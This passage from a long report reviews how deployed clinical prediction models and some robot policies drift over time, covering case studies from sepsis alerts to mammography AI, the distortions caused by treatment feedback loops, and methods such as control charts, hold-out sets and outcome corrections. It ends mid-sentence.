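*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven regression and machine-learning methods on records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. One set of models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Davis's team trained these models on admissions from 2003 and applied them to admissions up to 2012. The AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

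Over those years, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. By the end, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have predicted 24% more injuries than occurred. Yet the patients had become older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would normally raise the risk, so label shift probably does not explain the whole decline. Patients with similar records had probably become less likely to suffer a kidney injury, which is concept drift. Davis also found that when the relations between predictors and outcome changed, calibration drifted less in neural networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees, than in regressions. Davis therefore recommends checking regressions more often.

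EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, became badly calibrated over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the ratio of predicted to actual deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7. By then, a surgical unit with typical patients could have had a mortality of 5.6%, twice the average, and still have looked safer than expected.

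Calibration can also drift without making a model much less useful. In another follow-up, models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury kept stable AUROCs over several years, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis. A decision curve analysis, which weighs correct flags against false ones at different decision thresholds, showed no loss of clinical usefulness. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in different clinical areas of one large healthcare organisation and found consistent calibration drift, which was often the earliest detectable change.

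The largest follow-up concerns an algorithm that VA clinics use to identify patients at high risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) analysed 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. They applied the VA's original formula, fitted to 2016 data, to every year from 2016 to 2020. In their main analysis, they flagged the 10% of veterans with the highest scores.

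| Scores from December of | Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | Flagged veterans with that outcome | Share of all such outcomes that the algorithm flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% |

Kolla and colleagues estimate that the algorithm produced 18,288 more false positives in the last year than in the first. VA offices also use the flagged group to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, so a growing share of false positives makes that measure less reliable.

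But the algorithm detected about the same share of outcomes throughout. Because it always flags a tenth of veterans, its positive predictive value has to fall when outcomes become rarer. If its sensitivity had stayed at exactly 48.4%, the drop in outcomes would have reduced the positive predictive value from 18.2% to 14.4%, which is almost all of the observed decline. This may be why retraining without the inputs that had shifted most, such as the number of office visits, did not reduce the drift.

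Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 and associate the drift with the Covid-19 pandemic, but the pandemic can't easily explain the whole decline. The largest yearly fall in positive predictive value, nearly three percentage points, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day outcomes for the December 2019 scores were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic had only just begun to disrupt American hospitals.

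### The Epic Sepsis Model when Covid-19 arrived

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that gives hospital patients a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They used a decision threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first Covid-19 case.

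| Week beginning, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting 21 days before the first case to the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, while daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, raising the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The 410 additional alerts a day would account for the rest of the rise to 21%. The share generally increased at larger hospitals and varied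 more at smaller ones.

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. A simple control chart might have prompted a check sooner. A common version sets limits at the average plus or minus 2.66 times the typical change from one week to the next. For the 24 hospitals together, the eight weeks before the first case give limits of 8.2% and 9.9% for the share of patients with an alert. The share reached 10.6% in the week beginning on day 7, which would have triggered an alarm. The number of alerts was still normal that week, but the share had risen because the hospitals were emptying. The number of alerts would have crossed its own limit a week later. A single hospital's figures would be noisier, so its chart would need wider limits.

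Neither chart could show whether the alerts were wrong, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have identified people who were severely ill. But hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections, and even a correct alert takes a nurse's time. Michigan therefore had a reason to pause the alerts even without evidence that the model's error rate had risen.

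### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees instead of regression and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters. At each site they chose the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

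| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

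The new version outperformed the original at every site. The original ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

These results describe variation between sites, not drift over time. The data cover two months at Emory and about 17 months in Oregon, but the table has only one AUROC per site, so it would not show a decline at one hospital from, say, 0.90 to 0.84.

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they catch in hospital, which are harder to predict. That fits the higher AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth. If they are right, the model's performance might decline at a hospital that began to take more complicated cases, but testing this would require following the same hospital over time. The differences between sites do show that copying a threshold from one site to another is risky.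 Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would detect fewer than 60% of cases, even though both sites had fine-tuned the model on local data.

The AUROC also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If a laboratory took longer to process blood counts, the model would cover fewer patients in time, and a monitor that calculated the AUROC this way could miss the problem.

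### Two mammography systems and a newer machine

Researchers applied a commercial AI system called Mia to mammograms from 55,916 women screened by a breast-screening service in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Its results did not affect the women's care. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the service recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer had not previously evaluated Mia on the service's model of mammography machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

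After the manufacturer calculated a new threshold from local data, the researchers found a second problem. The system's monthly recall rate jumped at a different date for each of four machines, and the image files showed that each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software. The rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

The staggered dates make the software a much more likely cause than a change in the women attending. A national campaign or a new referral policy would have affected all the machines at once. After the update, the first human reader's recall rate stayed in a similar range and their sensitivity did not fall. The images were still good enough for people to interpret, so an ordinary check of image quality might have found nothing wrong.

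Rotalinti and colleagues cite the case as a reason to recalibrate decision thresholds for each software version. With separate thresholds for the old and new versions, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. Mia would have detected 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86.1% for the first reader.

Hospitals can look for such changes before they affect a model. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how machines acquire and process images. They used images of a standard test object, which UK services already take for quality control. A service that recorded these settings would know when an update happened without having to infer the date from the recall rate.

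Google's system at first recalled about 12% of women in its 2023 London deployment, at least seven percentage points more than the first human readers at either service. The differences are too large to be chance, even with only two weeks of data. In the older data from five services, the system had recalled 6.5% of women and the first readers 5.5%.

Kelly and colleagues name three likely contributors: newer machines, changes in how the human readers worked, and a different mix of women. The evidence is strongest for the machines. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. That difference alone could explain most of the excess if the London services had replaced nearly all their older machines by 2023. Mia's manufacturer, a different company, had calibrated its system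 on the Lorad Selenia, and Mia also had trouble with the Selenia Dimensions.

The human readers had become more specific, especially at the second service. This widened the gap between them and the system but could not have raised the system's recall rate. The number of cancers can't explain much of the rise either. Screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women, so even doubling that number would add less than one percentage point to the recall rate. Kelly and colleagues mention a difference in cancer prevalence, but it was between the two parts of the deployment, with more cancers after the threshold change. Other differences between the women of 2016 and those of 2023 may have mattered, but the study can't separate them from eight years of changes in equipment.

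The team chose the new thresholds to keep the AI's recall rate no more than two points above the first reader's. After recalibration, the gap was exactly two points at one service but still 5.3 points at the other, so the problem was only partly solved. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate drift, but think a large change in imaging may require retraining.

### A blood-culture tool that stayed within its limits

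Emergency doctors often order blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, for patients who turn out not to need them. Contaminated samples can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A team at Amsterdam University Medical Centers built a model that uses age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory results to estimate the chance of a positive culture, so that doctors can skip the test for patients at low risk.

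*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed this model from October 2021 to September 2022. The model ran in the hospital's record system and made predictions for 3,035 emergency visits. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions didn't affect who received a culture or treatment.

Several changes could have caused drift. The training data contained no patients with Covid-19, who now made up 10.8% of visits. From early 2022, the hospital changed its Covid-19 restrictions and treatment protocols every month. The share of cultures that came back positive had risen from 11.5% in the training data to 13.4%, and contamination had risen from 6.3% to 10.3%.

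Each month, the team plotted the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and the Brier score on control charts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for a positive culture and 0 for a negative one. None of the three measures crossed its limits during the year or in an extension to February 2023. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its limits, possibly because people were arriving with milder illness. An alarm on that share would have correctly detected a change in patients, but there was no sign that the change had worsened the model's performance.

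The full-year result is more convincing than the monthly charts. The average AUROC was 0.78, in the middle of the 0.75 to 0.81 range from earlier tests, and with about 400 positive cultures a large fall would have been visible. A typical month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures. By a standard approximation, a monthly AUROC would then have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so limits three standard deviations from the average would be roughly 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUROC had dropped to 0.70, a given month would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of falling below the lower limit.

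The charts were even less suited to detecting the kind of calibration drift that Davis found. Schinkel and colleagues treat the Brier score as a substitute for a calibration check. But if a well-calibrated model began to overestimate every patient's risk by five percentage points, its Brier score would rise by only 0.0025, which nobody would notice among monthly scores that ranged from 0.076 to 0.114. Plotting the average predicted risk next to the share of positive cultures would reveal such an error more directly. The study is good evidence against a large loss of ranking ability, but weaker evidence that the predicted risks stayed accurate.

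A Covid-19 model at 12 US hospitals also showed no clear decline. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Support Tool* divided about 19 weeks of live use into four periods and reported AUROCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. Each estimate was uncertain enough to hide a moderate change. The model was not very accurate to begin with, which a chart of its stability would not show.

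### How often models drift, and which cases reach a journal

None of these studies can show what share of deployed models drift. That would require listing the models in use and following all of them or a random sample. The validation of Epic's second version covered nine of the hundreds of hospitals that use it, and they were not a random sample. Schinkel and colleagues searched the medical literature up to May 2023 and found little research on whether deployed models drift. Most of the studies they found focused on retraining models instead.

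Published cases also depend on somebody noticing a problem. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes radiology AI monitoring as largely manual and reactive, with hospitals relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. These methods are more likely to reveal a model that flags too many patients than one that flags too few. Michigan's nurses complained about extra alerts, and the mammography teams saw recall rates that were clearly too high. A scanner update that cut a model's recall rate to a third might look like an improvement until the missed cancers appeared months or years later.

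Favorable results can reach publication through a model's developers, who have the data and expertise for a long follow-up and an interest in showing that their product works. Schinkel and colleagues evaluated a tool their own team had built, and Google employees took part in the London study. A hospital that switches off a disappointing model has little reason to write a paper about it.

The resulting bias could be large. Suppose 20 of 100 deployed models drift harmfully, and researchers publish half of those cases but only 5% of the stable ones. The literature would then contain ten cases of harmful drift and four of stability, so the published rate of harmful drift would be 71% instead of 20%. If hospitals noticed and published only one of the 20 harmful cases, along with the same four stable ones, the published rate would match the true 20% by coincidence.

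Explanations of drift may also be biased, because a famous event is easier to blame than a gradual change that nobody recorded. Covid-19 reached most hospitals within weeks, so few unaffected ones were left for comparison, and it changed the patients, the staff's routines and the number of planned operations at the same time. The Scottish software update was easier to trace because it reached one machine at a time. Hospitals could make other changes easier to trace by recording the dates of software updates, new laboratory tests and revised guidelines, and by introducing them at different times in different departments where that is safe.

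## When a model's own success looks like drift

Unlike a model that looks for cancer already present on a scan, a model that predicts a future illness can change whether the illness occurs, because staff act on its warnings. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the correct warning is counted as an error. Researchers call such treatments confounding medical interventions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that the more harm a model helps to prevent, the worse its measured performance becomes.

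### How recalibration can undo a benefit

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of kidney injury, and a preventive treatment halves that risk. A well-calibrated model predicts 40% and flags them all, since the decision threshold is 30%. Staff treat all 100, and 20 have a kidney injury, so the model seems to predict double the true risk.

An analyst therefore recalibrates the model to predict 20%. That is below the decision threshold, so the model no longer flags such patients, they go untreated and their risk returns to 40%. Now the model seems to predict half the true risk, and a second recalibration starts the cycle again.

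| Period | Predicted risk | Treatment | Injuries per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model introduced | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| After first recalibration | 20% | No | 40 |
| After second recalibration | 40% | Yes | 20 |

A drift alarm in either of the first two periods would be statistically correct, because starting treatment changed $P(Y \mid X)$, which is concept drift. But the patients' underlying risk stayed the same. If $Y(0)$ is the outcome without treatment and $Y(1)$ the outcome with it, the original model correctly predicted $P(Y(0)=1 \mid X) = 0.4$, while the records of treated patients contain only $Y(1)$. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk without treatment.

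The predictions can also settle at a misleading value. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If staff treat more intensively when the score is higher, the score may settle at 30% after repeated updates, because at that score staff give just enough treatment to bring the risk to 30%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, but the patient gets less treatment than the untreated risk of 50% would justify.

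Treatment can also distort measures of how well a model ranks patients. Ansari and colleagues took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated extra treatment for the patients it flagged. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the measured AUROC fell as low as 0.24, although the model was just as good at predicting what would happen without treatment. It fell below 0.5 because treatment prevented most illness among high-scoring patients, so the remaining cases were mainly in patients with low scores.

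### Retraining on altered records

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated retraining on such records, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often staff followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so a hospital that wanted to identify the same share of deaths would have had more false alarms.

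One model can also distort the data for another. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of a model that helps staff prevent sepsis and therefore some deaths, which changes the data for any later mortality model. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after a kidney-injury model had come into use. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A drift alarm on one model may therefore mean that another department has installed a different one.

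Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case and suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. The size of the losses depended on the simulated treatment effects and on how often staff followed the advice, which hospitals rarely know beforehand. The figures therefore show a range of possible damage but don't estimate how much occurs in practice.

### Good accuracy, worse care

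A model can also keep its accuracy after deployment while harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer patients palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

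To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients an artificial lung if their predicted survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. The AUROC rises because patients with a poor prognosis now do even worse. Retraining on such deaths would reinforce the mistake by lowering the model's prediction to 0%.

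van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC indicates benefit or harm:

| Whom staff treat under the new policy | Treatment before the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
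| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. The table applies only when the model adds one yes-or-no feature, staff previously treated everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same. The team offers the table for investigating past deployments, not for monitoring new ones.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. So for a model meant to improve treatment decisions, stable calibration can be a bad sign.

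This result assumes that nothing else changes. In the kidney example, suppose the untreated risk doubled to 80% while treatment still halved it. The observed risk would be 40%, as the model predicted, so a calibration monitor would miss a serious change in the patients.

### Monitoring patients' outcomes

One remedy is to monitor patient outcomes rather than the accuracy of predictions. In the radiotherapy example, the fall in survival would reveal the harm that the AUROC did not show.

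Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can't isolate the model's effect, because other policies and general trends also affect patients. Ansari and colleagues add that outcomes may fail to improve even when the model is accurate, because doctors don't trust it or no effective treatment exists.

van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Some doctors, chosen at random, get access to the model, and researchers compare their patients with those of the other doctors. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

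A hospital might therefore want to use an old trial to judge a new version of a model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses trials of earlier models to derive limits on the new version's effect. This requires assuming that correct predictions never harm patients and that doctors rely more on models that perform better. The first assumption could fail if doctors act against the predictions.

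### Withholding predictions at random

Another remedy is to hide the model's output for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, while the computer stores the model's predictions. In the kidney example, about 40% of held-out patients with a predicted risk of 40% would have an injury, showing that the model is still calibrated. The hospital could also retrain the model on this group.

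Studying only patients whose doctors saw the score and decided not to treat them isn't enough, because those patients may differ from the ones who got treatment. Doctors must also treat held-out patients as if the model didn't exist. If they have learned from the model which patients it tends to flag, the hold-out set no longer shows ordinary care.

Withholding the score can cause considerable harm. Holding out 100 patients at 40% risk of kidney injury gives only a rough estimate of that risk, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If treatment would have halved their risk, and they go untreated because nobody sees the score, about 20 of them would have preventable kidney injuries. Fewer would if doctors recognised some of the high-risk patients without the score.

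Retraining usually needs a larger group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best group size for a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years. Withholding scores from about 10,300 of the 400,000 women, or 2.6%, minimised the expected number of cases. A second method suggested 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. Both methods used synthetic data to estimate how fast the model improves with more training examples.

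The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor denies some patients useful information for the benefit of others, usually without their consent. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) also notes that randomised trials normally depend on genuine uncertainty about which option is better. If a model is known to help, there is no such uncertainty, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. This argument is weaker for an old model, since after years of possible drift a hospital may not know whether the model still helps.

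Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that giving every patient a score can be unethical. Updating a model on altered records gives everyone worse predictions, while a hold-out set limits the harm to a small group. They prove that, for a large enough population, a hold-out set of suitable size leads to less total harm than leaving the model alone or retraining it on everyone. But they assume that going without a score does limited harm and that hospitals have no other way to separate the effect of treatment. Their proof also doesn't settle whether it is fair to impose that harm on people who never agreed to it.

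Asking for volunteers would address consent, but volunteers may not resemble other patients, and a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Randomising whole hospitals would give patients in the same hospital the same care, but care would differ between hospitals. Held-out patients can still receive any treatment their doctor recommends, so the objection is less serious where the score plays a minor role.

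Chislett and colleagues therefore judge each case separately. They think a hold-out set could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish model that gives family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, because minutes can matter and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. Their distinction is persuasive, but it rules out randomisation for some of the models whose errors are most dangerous.

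*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes an alternative to withholding scores at random. Patients just above and just below a decision threshold have nearly the same risk, so a difference in their outcomes can show the effect of an intervention that only those above it receive. If the model or threshold has changed over time, the design compares patients by the risk scores they would have received under the different versions. It provides little information about the effect on patients far from the threshold.

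### Adding back the prevented outcomes

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the model prevented and correct its performance figures accordingly. Let $I$ be the treatment, and let $CE(I \mid \cdot)$ be its average effect on the risk of the outcome among treated patients, which is negative if the treatment helps. The effect of introducing the model is

$$CE(M) = CE(I \mid I_{\text{post}})\,P(I_{\text{post}}) - CE(I \mid I_{\text{pre}})\,P(I_{\text{pre}}),$$

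where "pre" and "post" refer to patients treated before and after deployment. If $D$ is the outcome and $A$ an alert, the corrected positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}.$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the model flags 100, whose untreated risk is 40%. The other 900 have a risk of 5%, so 45 of them have the outcome. Nobody received the treatment before the model was deployed. Now all 100 flagged patients do, which reduces their outcomes from 40 to 20. The treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points and reaches a tenth of all patients, so $CE(M) = -0.20 \times 0.1 = -0.02$. Correcting the observed PPV of 0.20 gives $0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40$. Adding the 20 prevented outcomes also raises sensitivity from the measured 20 out of 65 (31%) to 40 out of 85 (47%).

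The team tested the formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. The scenarios ranged from one where a new treatment was introduced with the model to one where another innovation, such as a new blood test, also encouraged the use of an existing treatment. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

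In practice, the hospital has to know how well the treatment works. If doctors give it mostly to patients who look worse in ways the records don't capture, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. If the hospital estimated a reduction of 10 percentage points instead of 20, the corrected PPV in the example would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. The simulation did not test this problem, because its clinicians decided whom to treat without using any information that the model lacked.

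The error matters less if the model hardly changes the number of treatments. When an intensive-care unit is always full, for example, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. The correction is then small, and so is its error, provided the bias in the estimated treatment effect is the same before and after deployment. The method also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

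Developers could instead build a model that predicts the outcome under a specified treatment. Adding treatment as an input to an ordinary model can backfire, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment raises risk. Causal methods are designed to remove this bias, but their results are hard to check. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) evaluated its predictions mainly by assuming that its own estimates of treatment effects were correct. The usual way to avoid this circularity required assumptions that its data did not support.

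### Monitoring without the missing outcomes

A monitor can also track only untreated patients, whose outcomes the treatment hasn't altered. They tend to have lower risks than other patients, so their overall error rate or AUROC would be misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a version of the CUSUM chart to compare predicted and observed risks among untreated patients with similar predictions.

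This works if, among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it. It can also work if doctors tend to treat the sicker patients, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% used to have the outcome 35% of the time, because doctors treated the sickest. If the figure rises to 45% and the bias hasn't changed, the underlying risk has risen by 10 percentage points. But if doctors notice the model failing and rely more on their own judgement, the bias changes and can hide part of the drift.

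Doctors' trust in the model can also delay the detection of drift. In simulations where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the monitor took much longer to detect drift that mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated. In the kidney example, where staff treat every flagged patient, there would be no flagged patients left to monitor.

The team also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. By then the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so the alarm did not identify the cause.

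*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares six designs for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. The treatment was a follow-up appointment within five days. Each design paired one of three criteria with one of two data sources: data in which appointments were assigned partly at random, or data in which doctors decided freely who got one.

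| What the monitor checks | Needed if treatment is randomised | Needed if doctors decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overall predictive values | Every patient could receive either option | The same, no unrecorded reasons for treatment that affect the outcome, and a preliminary study of doctors' choices |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | As above | As above |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | No further assumption | No unrecorded reasons for treatment that affect the outcome |

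The designs for predictive values give extra weight to patients who received an unusual treatment. If a patient had a one-in-ten chance of not getting an appointment and didn't get one, that outcome counts ten times, to represent similar patients who did. When doctors almost always follow the model, the weights become very large, or there are no such patients to weight.

In the simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, the check for overly extreme risks detected drift most reliably. Randomising treatment helped when the drift affected patients with an appointment, but slowed detection when it affected those without one, because doctors already gave most patients no appointment.

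Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme risks in ordinary records is a reasonable choice here. It avoids randomisation, but an alarm could mean that the model was poorly calibrated from the start, so the hospital may first need to recalibrate it. Ansari and colleagues object that neither of the Feng methods estimates how much performance has changed, which a hospital would want to know before altering a model that may be working well.

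## Robots, vehicles and brain implants followed in use

Researchers have followed some clinical models for years and across millions of patients. The most comparable studies of robot policies cover two or three months and a few machines. However, an engineer can run a frozen policy on the same task repeatedly, which isn't possible with patients. If the results change, the likely cause is the machine or its surroundings.

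### Robot arms over two months

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built stations that test policies on robot arms around the clock. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 images, classifies each attempt as a success or failure. Another policy then resets the scene, for instance by closing a drawer. If resets keep failing, the system messages a person. In one 24-hour run of about 850 attempts, people had to help three times.

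The team looked for ageing by testing two frozen policies on three tasks and repeating the tests two months later. The stations ran for about 200 hours in between.

| Successes in 50 attempts | OpenVLA, first test | OpenVLA, two months later | Open π0, first test | Open π0, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 39 | 40 | 30 | 29 |
| Close a drawer | 48 | 46 | 45 | 46 |
| Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

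Total successes fell from 175 to 169 in 300 attempts, a drop of two percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of about eight to a gain of about four. The results rule out a large decline but not a modest one, and for a single task even a fall from 60% to 45% could be chance. The model that judges success and the policy that resets the scene were both still 96% accurate. The only wear the team mentions is light scratching on the drawer, too faint to show in the small images the policies receive.

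Conditions at the stations were mild, with constant lighting, tape holding the drawer in place, and software limiting the force in each joint. The system also repeats any attempt in which a motor fails and excludes the failed attempt from the score. Motors could therefore fail twice as often without lowering the success rate, so anyone using such a station to detect drift should track motor failures separately.

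The robots drifted within a single day. Zhou and colleagues ran nine consecutive 50-attempt tests of one policy over about 11 hours. Results stayed within the normal range for seven tests, then fell after about eight hours. The team attributes the drop to overheating motors in the robot arm, which costs less than $3,500, and now pauses testing for 20 minutes every six hours. Because the fault was in the machine, retraining the policy on data from hot motors would have been the mistake that *Physical AI* warns against.

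### The humanoid that strayed further

The dancing humanoid's problem lasted longer. It strayed further in October 2026 than it had three months earlier. Its policy had not changed, so the cause must be the robot, its surroundings or chance variation between a few performances. Calibration is the main suspected cause, and it had caused trouble before. The manufacturer had helped reduce an error in the measured sideways tilt from 0.47° to 0.08°, and hand-edited joint settings are the main suspected cause of one robot's drift while walking.

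Recalibrating the robot and repeating the dance several times would be a direct test. Shehata is still investigating with the manufacturer. The robot did not fall in the October recordings, so a monitor that counted only falls would not have detected the change.

Another option is to make the policy less sensitive to errors in its estimated position. For an earlier version, Shehata added a constant false offset of up to 15 centimetres to the position readings during training, and the robot then reacted visibly less to its estimated position. The training for the 9.7-minute dance did not include this offset. Restoring it might keep the robot closer to its place on stage, but it could also hide a worsening calibration fault.

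### Takeovers as a monitoring signal

In many robot systems, a person can take control when the policy performs poorly. A takeover can prevent a failure, much as treatment can prevent an illness that a model predicted, so the combined success rate of the robot and person is a poor measure of the policy's performance. But the system can record every takeover, and the share of time under human control can serve as a proxy for that performance.

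*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a person constantly watches the robot and takes over with a hand-held controller whenever it has made a mistake or seems about to. With this help, the tasks succeeded 100% of the time. The team tested the policy separately by letting it work alone, and tracked the percentage of recorded steps under human control in each round of deployment.

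The recordings then return to training. Sirius sorts every step into one of four classes and gives each class $c$ the weight

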